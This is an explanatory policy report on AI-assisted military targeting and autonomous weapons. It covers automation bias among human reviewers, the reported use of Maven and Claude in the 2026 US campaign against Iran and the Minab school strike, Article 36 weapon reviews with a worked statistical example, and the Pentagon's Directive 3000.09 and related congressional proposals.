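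The example also helps explain why reviewers stop checking. A person who approves everything is right nine times out of ten. If better software cut the errors to one in 100, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each target would see a wrong proposal about once every 17 hours of work.

Software can be much less than 90% accurate. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are old and concern labelling objects rather than choosing targets, but they suggest that people could improve on the software's results.

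### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States used AI on a much larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

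The military has confirmed that it used AI, but not which systems. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" were sifting data and had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He said humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name the tools.

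According to Brennan, the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built from Project Maven, is central to identifying and ranking targets, and Anthropic's language model Claude is an additional reasoning layer within it. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. None of this shows how long anyone spent checking a particular target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that review times were "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure.

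Maven saves labour as well as time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier exercise in which 20 people using Maven did what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Twenty people working eight hours each have 160 hours between them, slightly too little to spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, even if they did nothing else. An army that uses automation only to cut staff and strike faster leaves few people to check the results. It could instead use some of the saved labour for verification.

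On the first day, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, which could have happened even if, as Cooper claims, humans make the final decisions. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. A UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Whether AI contributed to the strike is a separate question.

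The public evidence about the US strike that likely hit a school in Iran points mainly to old data and human decisions. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two sources who knew the preliminary findings and said US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The school stood beside an Iranian naval base and remained in the records as part of it. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary that an analyst had reportedly questioned the record as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating the school as a target.

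The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the targeting platform contained alerts that intelligence needed rechecking. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites anonymous sources who said senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets. If the sources are right, time pressure was a more direct cause than automation bias, because the commanders overrode the software's warnings. However, the military had had years to correct the record.

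AI may still have contributed. A program that ranks targets could have given an outdated record a high score, or the pace that AI made possible could have discouraged people from checking again. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Investigators examined whether AI models were at fault, according to The New York Times, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by 26 November 2026. There is no public proof yet of whether AI nominated the school as a target.

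Evidence from other American campaigns is also inconclusive. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which increased after Maven was introduced. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, so the increase doesn't show that Maven caused the harm, but it does count against assuming that such software makes strikes safer.

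### What might improve supervision

The best evidence from military participants is for training, but it comes from comparing cadets with civilians. A stronger test would randomly assign soldiers to different courses and measure how many planted errors they caught. The Patriot inquiry suggests that courses should include practice with false alarms, because crews who had rarely practised with them were poorly prepared when one occurred. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that training should go well beyond the basics.

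Interfaces that show uncertainty can direct attention to the proposals most likely to be wrong. People do respond to information about reliability. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. But the label did not show whether a particular answer was right, so a reassuring label could lead people to accept a mistake.

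Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a related problem in an online fact-checking experiment with civilians. Participants gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy for that task was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. This would be dangerous for targeting, because software that relies on an old database can be confident and wrong. A display could instead show the age and source of each piece of evidence, but even that may fail if commanders can dismiss the warnings without explanation, as they reportedly did before Minab.

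The reasoning for independent second checks is stronger than the evidence that they work. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to question an algorithm's output and verify it independently. In the example, a second reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining errors cuts them from 20 to four. But if both reviewers rely on the same wrong record, the second may catch none of them. For the school in Minab, a useful check would have been a recent satellite image or a public map rather than another person's approval. It might also help to ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

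Limiting how many targets a reviewer can approve per hour directly addresses time pressure. A cap of six would allow ten minutes for each target, but the reviewer might not use that time to check it. The Patriot inquiry supports slowing decisions down, because a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. No public trial appears to have tested a cap in targeting, and a cap would lead to deaths if it delayed an urgent strike on a launcher about to fire. It would be easier to justify for planned strikes on buildings, because the target will usually still be there an hour later.

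A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, proposes that people make their judgements before the engagement, when they have full information and no deadline. This would help with fast attacks, but judgements go out of date, as the Minab record shows. Early approval therefore needs an expiry date or a final check for changes.

Armies also need to check results afterwards to know whether any of these remedies work. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such checks matter more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. According to Cohen, the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week after Minab, but by early July had not ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. A US official said a separate investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources said Central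 Command had restricted access to the interviews, so officers who were still planning strikes could not learn from them.

### Why rules on autonomous weapons miss this software

Software that only nominates targets, such as Maven or Lavender, is outside both the US and the UN definitions of autonomous weapons, so the UN drafts' limits on area, duration and types of target do not apply to it.

A provisional UN text from May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, told states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. But it covered only lethal autonomous weapons systems, so it largely left out analysts who approve a machine's suggestions all day, even though they are especially exposed to the bias. A loitering munition such as the Harpy would face more specific rules than software that lists thousands of people as possible targets. The legal duty to verify targets still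 applies to the software's proposals, but no specific standard sets how much checking they need.

Extending the rules to all decision-support software would create its own problems, because the category could include maps, spreadsheets and tools that protect people. Brennan cites an American general who said AI had cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to aircrew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Governments are unlikely to accept strict limits on such software.

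A narrower rule could regulate how people approve targets, not the software. It could require an army to record what evidence each reviewer saw, how long the review took and how often reviewers rejected proposals. An army could also mix known false targets with the real ones, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. If a reviewer approved a false target, the army would remove it before it reached a weapon. This would measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. That figure matters most in the example, and no army publishes it.

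## Legal review before a weapon is used

Lavender and similar software fall outside the US and UN definitions of autonomous weapons, but an older duty may still cover them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state may not use a weapon that would be prohibited in all circumstances, and must restrict how its forces use one that would be prohibited only in some.

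Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that Israel's Lavender software, which proposes targets, is a means of warfare because it directly affects the country's ability to attack, even though people make the final decisions. On this reading, a party to the Protocol would have to review such a program, but not one that only maps terrain. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review software that only proposes targets.

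### Who conducts reviews

Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that reviews are the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons. Both have a practical reason to review weapons, because customary law forbids those that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. But either government could change its review policy more easily than a party could leave the Protocol.

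The ICRC maintains that every state has a duty to review new weapons, because the Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan agrees in part, but thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, requiring a review only before a weapon enters the field and only against humanitarian law. Article 36 requires review from the first study of a weapon, against all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

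Many parties probably ignore the duty. Buchan cites a July 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews, or at most about one for every nine parties. The count is old, and some states may conduct reviews without saying so.

A few governments publish their procedures for reviewing weapons. Australia released a guide in 2024, Denmark and the United States describe their rules in military manuals, and the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) explains the British process. The reviews are often classified, so outsiders rarely learn what a state concluded about a particular weapon.

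### Reviewing one munition

Article 36 does not prescribe a method, but Buchan sets out a sequence that most reviews could follow. The example here is an invented munition, a small winged aircraft that hunts truck-mounted rocket launchers. It searches a set area for up to 30 minutes, using a camera and a neural network trained to recognize launchers. It dives onto the first match and explodes. Operators can call it off by radio unless the enemy jams the link.

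The reviewers first establish what the system consists of and how the army intends to use it. They count the camera, the network and the software for setting the search area as part of the system, because the munition cannot attack without them. They assess the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The army expects to use it here over open farmland behind the front.

Next they check the treaties that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as chemical weapons, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. The munition has a single ordinary explosive warhead, so it passes. An incendiary warhead would face further restrictions, and Buchan proposes that reviewers forbid an autonomous incendiary weapon from targeting people. No treaty yet restricts a weapon specifically because a machine selects its targets, so the reviewers learn nothing about the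 neural network from this step.

They then apply two general rules. The ban on unnecessary suffering concerns what a weapon does to the soldiers it hits, and an ordinary warhead passes whoever or whatever aims it. The ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature is harder to apply. It asks whether users can direct the munition at a specific military objective and limit its effects. According to the ICRC, the answer depends on four things:

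- whether the target profile describes only military objectives
- whether the sensor accurately detects the features in that profile
- whether the software reliably triggers a strike on the right information
- whether the strike hits what the software selected

A target profile for rocket launchers is sound in principle, since a rocket launcher is a military objective by nature. But a crane lorry or a fire engine may look much like one from above, so the reviewers need test data.

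Reviewers cannot judge the proportionality of every future attack in advance, but Buchan says they should ask whether the weapon makes it harder for commanders to comply with rules like proportionality, and attach conditions if it does.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers show the munition 300 civilian vehicles that resemble launchers, in independent trials, and it attacks none of them. The true error rate may still be above zero. If the munition attacks a civilian lookalike with probability *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

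(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A munition with a true error rate of 1% would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass 22% of the time. As a shortcut, dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives roughly the same ceiling on the error rate.

| Clean, independent trials | Highest compatible error rate | Wrongful attacks per 10,000 lookalikes at that rate |
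|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the ceiling, but the trials alone cannot show that. Article 36 does not set an acceptable rate, so the reviewers have to consider what an error rate at the ceiling would lead to where the army plans to fight. If the munition passes two lookalikes and no launcher on a mission over farmland, a 1% error rate gives it about a 2% chance of attacking one of them. If it passes 200 in a town, the chance is about 87%. The same test result could therefore support approving the munition for use over farmland but not in towns.

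The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers filmed ten vehicles 30 times each, and the network always gave the same result for a given vehicle, they would have only ten independent trials, and the ceiling would be 26%. A reviewer who sees "300 trials, no errors" in a summary needs to know how many different vehicles, places and days were involved.

Even when trials are independent, their results apply only to the conditions tested. Suppose the munition makes no errors in summer but attacks 10% of lookalikes in snow. If a fifth of its encounters are in snow, its overall error rate is 2%, twice the upper limit that the summer tests seemed to establish. Patriot's failures in 2003 also occurred in conditions its designers had not prepared for.

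Simulations can add thousands of trials cheaply. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS told states to include "realistic simulations" in their testing. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, warns that simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, and cannot reliably test more complex ones. That seems too sweeping, because a simulation can expose a fault in a complex system. But finding no faults in simulation is weaker evidence, since simulated snow may lack whatever confuses a camera in real snow. Reviewers could use simulations to look for failures and field trials to estimate how often they occur.

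The *Field manual* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, helps states choose settings for analysing autonomous weapons by providing ready-made scenarios. These could be especially useful to governments that cannot build their own models.

### Why AI makes reviews harder

Engineers often cannot explain a neural network's answers, so Buchan warns that a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". For example, a network might have learned to recognise launchers by the muddy tracks around them in the training pictures. It would then do well in tests with similar pictures but badly when the launchers were on a paved road.

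The ICRC concludes that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it does, and compares using one to "blind firing". Few neural networks would pass if users had to explain every output, but the ICRC also says that users must be able to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". Extensive tests might provide that certainty for a network that no longer changes and operates in narrow conditions. They could not do so for a network that keeps learning during an attack, because the version that strikes may differ from the one the reviewers approved. The ICRC considers weapons that keep learning in this way likely to be unlawful, and has similar doubts about complex swarms whose members interact in unforeseen ways.

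Buchan also gives the example of an enemy altering a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military vehicle. Random trials would probably miss this, so reviewers also need results from testers who try to deceive the weapon.

Much of the evidence needed for a legal review belongs to the manufacturer. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja report that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent companies from sharing performance data with governments. A government has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can make access to test data a condition of purchase. It must also conduct its own review, because Article 36 does not let a buyer rely on the seller's assurances or another state's approval.

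Lawyers can rarely judge this evidence without technical help. Article 36 does not require a standing committee, and some experts on cyber operations believe that advice from a commander's legal adviser can sometimes replace a formal review. Buchan doubts this would work for complex AI, since an adviser in the field may have no engineers to consult.

### Conditions and the decision

If the reviewers conclude that the munition is lawful over farmland but that nobody has shown it to be safe in towns or snow, they can approve it with conditions. They might limit it to daylight searches of snow-free farmland, require the army to check for civilian traffic before each launch, and forbid the munition's software from learning after the tests. They could also require a mechanism that disables the munition when the search ends.

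Buchan describes a similar case, in which an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun distinguishes civilians from fighters well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers would give commanders a checklist to ensure they used it only in conditions where it had performed well. Australia's guide also allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful but attach "employment considerations".

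Reviewers can also set conditions on software that supports targeting. Israel's Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes after Lavender has flagged them, and an attack there is likely to endanger their families and neighbours. Buchan argues that reviewers must warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm and require them to estimate it carefully before each attack. Reviewers should also prompt commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller bomb.

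The conditions set in a legal review don't help if they stay in a classified file. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting on autonomous weapons stressed that users and their legal advisers need to know the conditions under which reviewers approved a weapon. An army can put these conditions into its rules of engagement, but soldiers under pressure may ignore those rules. Some conditions would be more dependable if they were built into the weapon. For example, software could reject a search area that includes a town, though it would need an accurate map.

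The reviewers can also ask for more tests or reject the weapon. Goussac and Liivoja argue that if the expected use is found to be unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of the weapon. Officials may still turn down a lawful weapon because it is unreliable, too expensive or contrary to policy. The Pentagon, for example, has a separate policy review for some autonomous weapons.

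### When an update needs a new review

Suppose six months later the manufacturer retrains the network to recognise launchers under camouflage nets. The aircraft and warhead are the same, but the munition may now also attack lorries under tarpaulins. The 300 clean trials tested the old network, so they may no longer show how the munition will behave. Whether the army must conduct another review depends on whose rule it follows.

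| Source | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|
| Britain (2016) | Any change in a system's use or capability |
| Buchan (2026) | A material change |
| ICRC (2026) | A change that affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, including through machine learning |
| UN draft (December 2025) | A change with "a significant impact" on identifying, selecting or engaging targets, or on the expected effects |
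| Australia (2024) | Review continues throughout the weapon's life |

Belgium also conducts a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function, according to an officer's account on an ICRC blog. Buchan opposes continuous review. In Buchan's view, a state would not need a new review to make a drone lighter and save fuel, but would need one to modify software that defends its own networks so that it can attack the enemy's.

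Stop Killer Robots wants states to delete "significant" from the UN draft because the word invites permissive interpretations. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether retraining has had a significant effect until someone tests the new network. A state that tested only after significant changes would therefore miss some of them. A better rule would require the army to repeat a standard set of tests after every change to the software that recognises or selects targets. Lawyers would conduct a full review if the results got worse, or if the army wanted to use the weapon in a new setting or against a new type of target. Changes to other parts of the weapon, such as fitting a lighter wing, would usually require neither the tests nor a full review.

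This would be expensive for software that changes every few weeks, because the army would need about 3,000 new clean trials after each update to restore a ceiling of 0.1%. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing the product. They say this may not fit a review process built around a single purchase. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms (2025)* uses cyber weapons as a guide to when learning systems need another review, since they also change over time.

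### Whether reviews make new law unnecessary

The group Article 36 (2016), which takes its name from the provision, reported that some states saw wider use of reviews as a necessary response to autonomous weapons, especially while there was no international agreement. Others argue that proper reviews would make new rules unnecessary. Reviews already apply to every new weapon, take place before anyone is harmed, and can set conditions for a particular munition, which a treaty covering all autonomous weapons cannot do. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, accepts that rigorous reviews under existing law should lead to many of the limits it proposes.

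States interpret existing law differently, which weakens this argument, because two honest and thorough reviews of the same weapon could reach different conclusions. A reviewer who followed the ICRC would allow the invented munition only where no civilians are present and would probably insist on a means of stopping it in time. A reviewer who accepted Israel's view that people can exercise judgement entirely before activation might approve it for a busier area and without a radio link.

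Secrecy makes it hard to tell such a disagreement from a careless review. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support. Each government therefore judges the weapons it wants to use, usually without outside scrutiny, and most are not known to have a review procedure.

Governments have tried to reduce these differences by comparing methods. Fourteen states did so at a forum in 2015, and Australia has convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons since 2023. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems (2025)* summarises the third, held in Geneva in March 2025, where government experts presented their countries' practices. Such meetings can spread good methods, but they are voluntary and do not give outsiders the results of particular reviews. States could safely publish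 more about their procedures, including what triggers a new review and who can waive a condition. Test results are more sensitive because they could show an enemy, for example, that a munition performs badly in snow.

Reviews also leave out most of the moral case against autonomous weapons. Buchan concludes from state practice that the Martens clause only guides the interpretation of other rules, so reviewers do not have to test a weapon against public conscience. On that view, a munition that attacked soldiers accurately could pass its review even if most people found it abhorrent.

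States would still need legal reviews to check their weapons against a treaty. Buchan argues that a state must repeat a review when its legal obligations change. Some governments already consider likely future law to avoid paying for weapons they may soon have to give up. If the instrument that states have agreed to draft in Geneva becomes binding, states that join it would have to re-examine the autonomous weapons they already own.

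## How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

In the United States, three senior Pentagon officials must approve some autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it uses them. These weapons also need a legal review. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a shorter version from 2012. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does, and the officials may approve a weapon that attacks with nobody watching.

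### Whether the 2023 version still applies

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the defense secretary on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the 3 September deadline. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, though the department may have revised it without announcing it.

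Michael Horowitz, who ran the automation-bias experiments with Kahn, also helped write Pentagon policy under President Biden. He told Breaking Defense that the department had announced an update before Trump's order, and that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. The update's effect will depend largely on its wording, about which the memorandum gives few details. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Applied literally to weapons, that would be stricter than the 2023 directive, because nobody can correct a munition that has lost its radio link. The paragraph ordering the update does not mention human judgment, so the new version could keep, weaken or drop the human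 judgment standard.

### How the department classifies a weapon

The directive applies to the whole department and covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed craft, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system, which would include software that only nominates targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

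A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its target. The target can be a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but it can't be a model of tank. A missile that the army fires at a column of rocket launchers is therefore semi-autonomous, even if its software picks which launcher to hit.

The classification also depends on what the users intend. Some homing missiles lock onto a target only after launch and may be unable to tell the chosen tank from another nearby. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only chosen targets are in view when the sensor switches on. An inspector could not confirm the crew's tactics by examining the missile.

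Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, by attacking equipment during a sudden or massed attack
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous craft by attacking equipment
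- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it

"Supervised" means that an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption for defending uncrewed craft is surprisingly wide because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed, even though the case for automatic fire is weaker when no crew is in danger.

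Weapons covered by these exemptions still require testing, operator training and legal review. The department's purchasing rules must also require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before use. But the armed service that wants the weapon makes the initial decision on whether it is exempt. It can ask the department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice, though the directive does not require it to.

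### The two reviews

Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The working group, whose members include lawyers, testers and AI specialists, supports these officials.

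Formal development starts after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so research and early prototypes need no approval. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype. A service therefore cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon experimental while using it in combat.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that commanders and operators can exercise it |
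| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits, or else the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the chance and the consequences | Safeguards are in place, and the department monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
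| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct faults |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training, clear displays and procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

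At both stages, officials also check AI systems against the department's ethical principles. The limits on time and area still matter at the second stage because the directive's general policy requires tests to give confidence that the weapon will stay within them.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of these checks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. An official reviewing a munition that had completed 300 trials without a failure, and so had a possible error rate of up to 1%, could not tell from the directive whether that was good enough.

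### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts vehicles

Suppose the US Navy wants a new gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. Like Phalanx, the gun is autonomous under the directive. But it is exempt from senior review because it is supervised, attacks equipment and protects a crewed ship from an attack that may last only seconds. The Navy records the reason for the exemption and continues with its ordinary tests, training and legal review.

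The gun would lose its exemption if the navy sent it out on an uncrewed boat to hunt for targets, used it against people, or made it too fast for the sailor to stop in time. The exemption probably covers firing at a crewed enemy speedboat, because the boat is equipment, but this case is harder because the people aboard would die.

Patriot batteries, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, would probably qualify for the same exemption. Defensive weapons are exempt from senior review because a person often has no time to approve each shot, not because their record is especially good. For these weapons, the quality of testing matters more than the number of officials who approve them.

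The second example is the hypothetical munition that searches farmland for truck-mounted rocket launchers. The army chooses a type of target rather than a particular group of targets, so the munition is autonomous. It is used for attack, not defense, so no exemption applies.

Before formal development, the army sends a request to the under secretary for policy. It must explain, among other things, how the design accounts for the danger to crane lorries and fire engines that look like launchers. It must also show that the munition will stay within its search area and 30-minute limit, or else end the attack or seek an operator's input. Jamming would cut off contact with the operator, so the software must then end the attack on its own. After testing, the army submits the results for the second review. Officials can refuse approval at either stage, in which case the army may not develop or field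 the munition.

Approval covers only the weapon as officials examined it. Both reviews must be repeated if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those covered by the earlier approval. Using the munition in towns would probably require new reviews, but it is unclear whether retraining its network to recognise launchers under camouflage nets would.

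The army could avoid both reviews by removing the search mode, so that a pilot had to mark each lorry first. Under the directive, commanders must not modify such a weapon to operate autonomously, or use it that way, without approval, but restoring the search mode might take only a software update.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. One likely source of the error is the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which sounds as if a person must approve each strike. Another may be the list of exemptions. Weapons outside the list can still go ahead if they pass the reviews, but it is easy to misread the list as the only weapons allowed.

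The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "operating state", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". The Congressional Research Service reads the standard as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

Suppose one commander launches a single munition for half an hour over fields that a drone has just shown to be empty. Another reads a one-page summary and launches 500 munitions for a day across a province. Both have decided how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive does not specify where between these two cases the commander's judgment becomes inadequate, how long before a strike the decision may be made, or how many attacks one decision may cover.

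Some flexibility is necessary, since a rule strict enough for the 500 munitions could make the ship's gun useless. The larger problem is that the senior officials decide case by case and the department does not routinely publish their reasons, so engineers, allies and the public cannot learn from past decisions what counts as appropriate.

### Waivers and enforcement

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver may last. A waiver removes the senior review and its checks, but the Pentagon must still test the weapon and conduct a legal review. Soldiers could therefore receive a weapon even though no senior official had confirmed that its users could exercise appropriate judgment.

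Enforcement depends on the department's own officials, who conduct the reviews and grant any waivers, and the directive sets no specific penalty for a service that misclassifies a weapon. The most independent check is probably the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the results are good enough. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

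These internal rules matter more when AI suppliers accept contracts for "any lawful use", because those suppliers add no limits of their own. The Pentagon would also need to update the directive if the planned Autonomous Warfare Command developed its own weapons, since the directive requires only the military departments, the special operations command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review.

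### What Congress requires

Congress has not made the directive law. Instead, it has used three annual defence acts to learn how the Pentagon applies it.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, and the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed | Every year until the end of 2029 |
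| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver, with the reasons, the weapon covered and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. This makes it easier for members of Congress to discuss a waiver openly, but the notice goes to the committees, not the public. It can also come late. If the Pentagon had issued a waiver on the first day of its 2026 campaign against Iran, it could have waited until day 30 to report it, by which time US forces had struck thousands of targets. Congress can object, hold hearings or withhold money, but the Pentagon does not need its consent to issue a waiver.

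The three acts also don't ensure that Congress learns when a service wrongly decides that a weapon is exempt. The service wouldn't seek a waiver for that weapon, so Congress wouldn't receive a waiver notice. Congress might discover the mistake through the annual report, but only if the service lists the weapon as autonomous.

Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service presumably does not count defences such as Phalanx as weapons of this kind. There appears to be no public list of the weapons that officials have reviewed, and no public count of approvals, refusals and waivers. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell how often, if ever, the Pentagon has bypassed the reviews.

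### Proposals to make human judgment a legal requirement

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would write much of the directive into law. The text closely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It would require appropriate levels of human judgment and make the existing review process a legal requirement. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so its supporters include people who want many more such systems.

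According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would go beyond the directive in several ways. Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still let it help with nuclear targeting. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid AI from helping with nuclear targeting.

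If officials read the supervision and manual-control clauses strictly, the text would rule out some weapons that the directive allows. Nobody supervises a munition like Harpy once it begins to search, and a self-destruct timer might satisfy the clause on ending an attack but not the one on manual control. The text would change little if officials decided that careful mission planning counted as supervision.

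A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The human-judgment rule was still a proposal at the start of September. A House Armed Services Committee draft contains a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, so the two chambers would have to reconcile their texts. Another Senate bill would write into law a definition of autonomous weapons close to the directive's (U.S. Congress, S. 4656).

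Putting the standard in a statute would prevent a defense secretary from dropping it without Congress. That protection is useful while the directive is under revision. But a law that required "appropriate" judgment without defining "appropriate" would leave the Pentagon to decide what the word means, as it does now.

### Too slow or too weak?

Critics of the review process worry that it delays weapons soldiers need. NSPM-11 criticizes earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" in adopting AI. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

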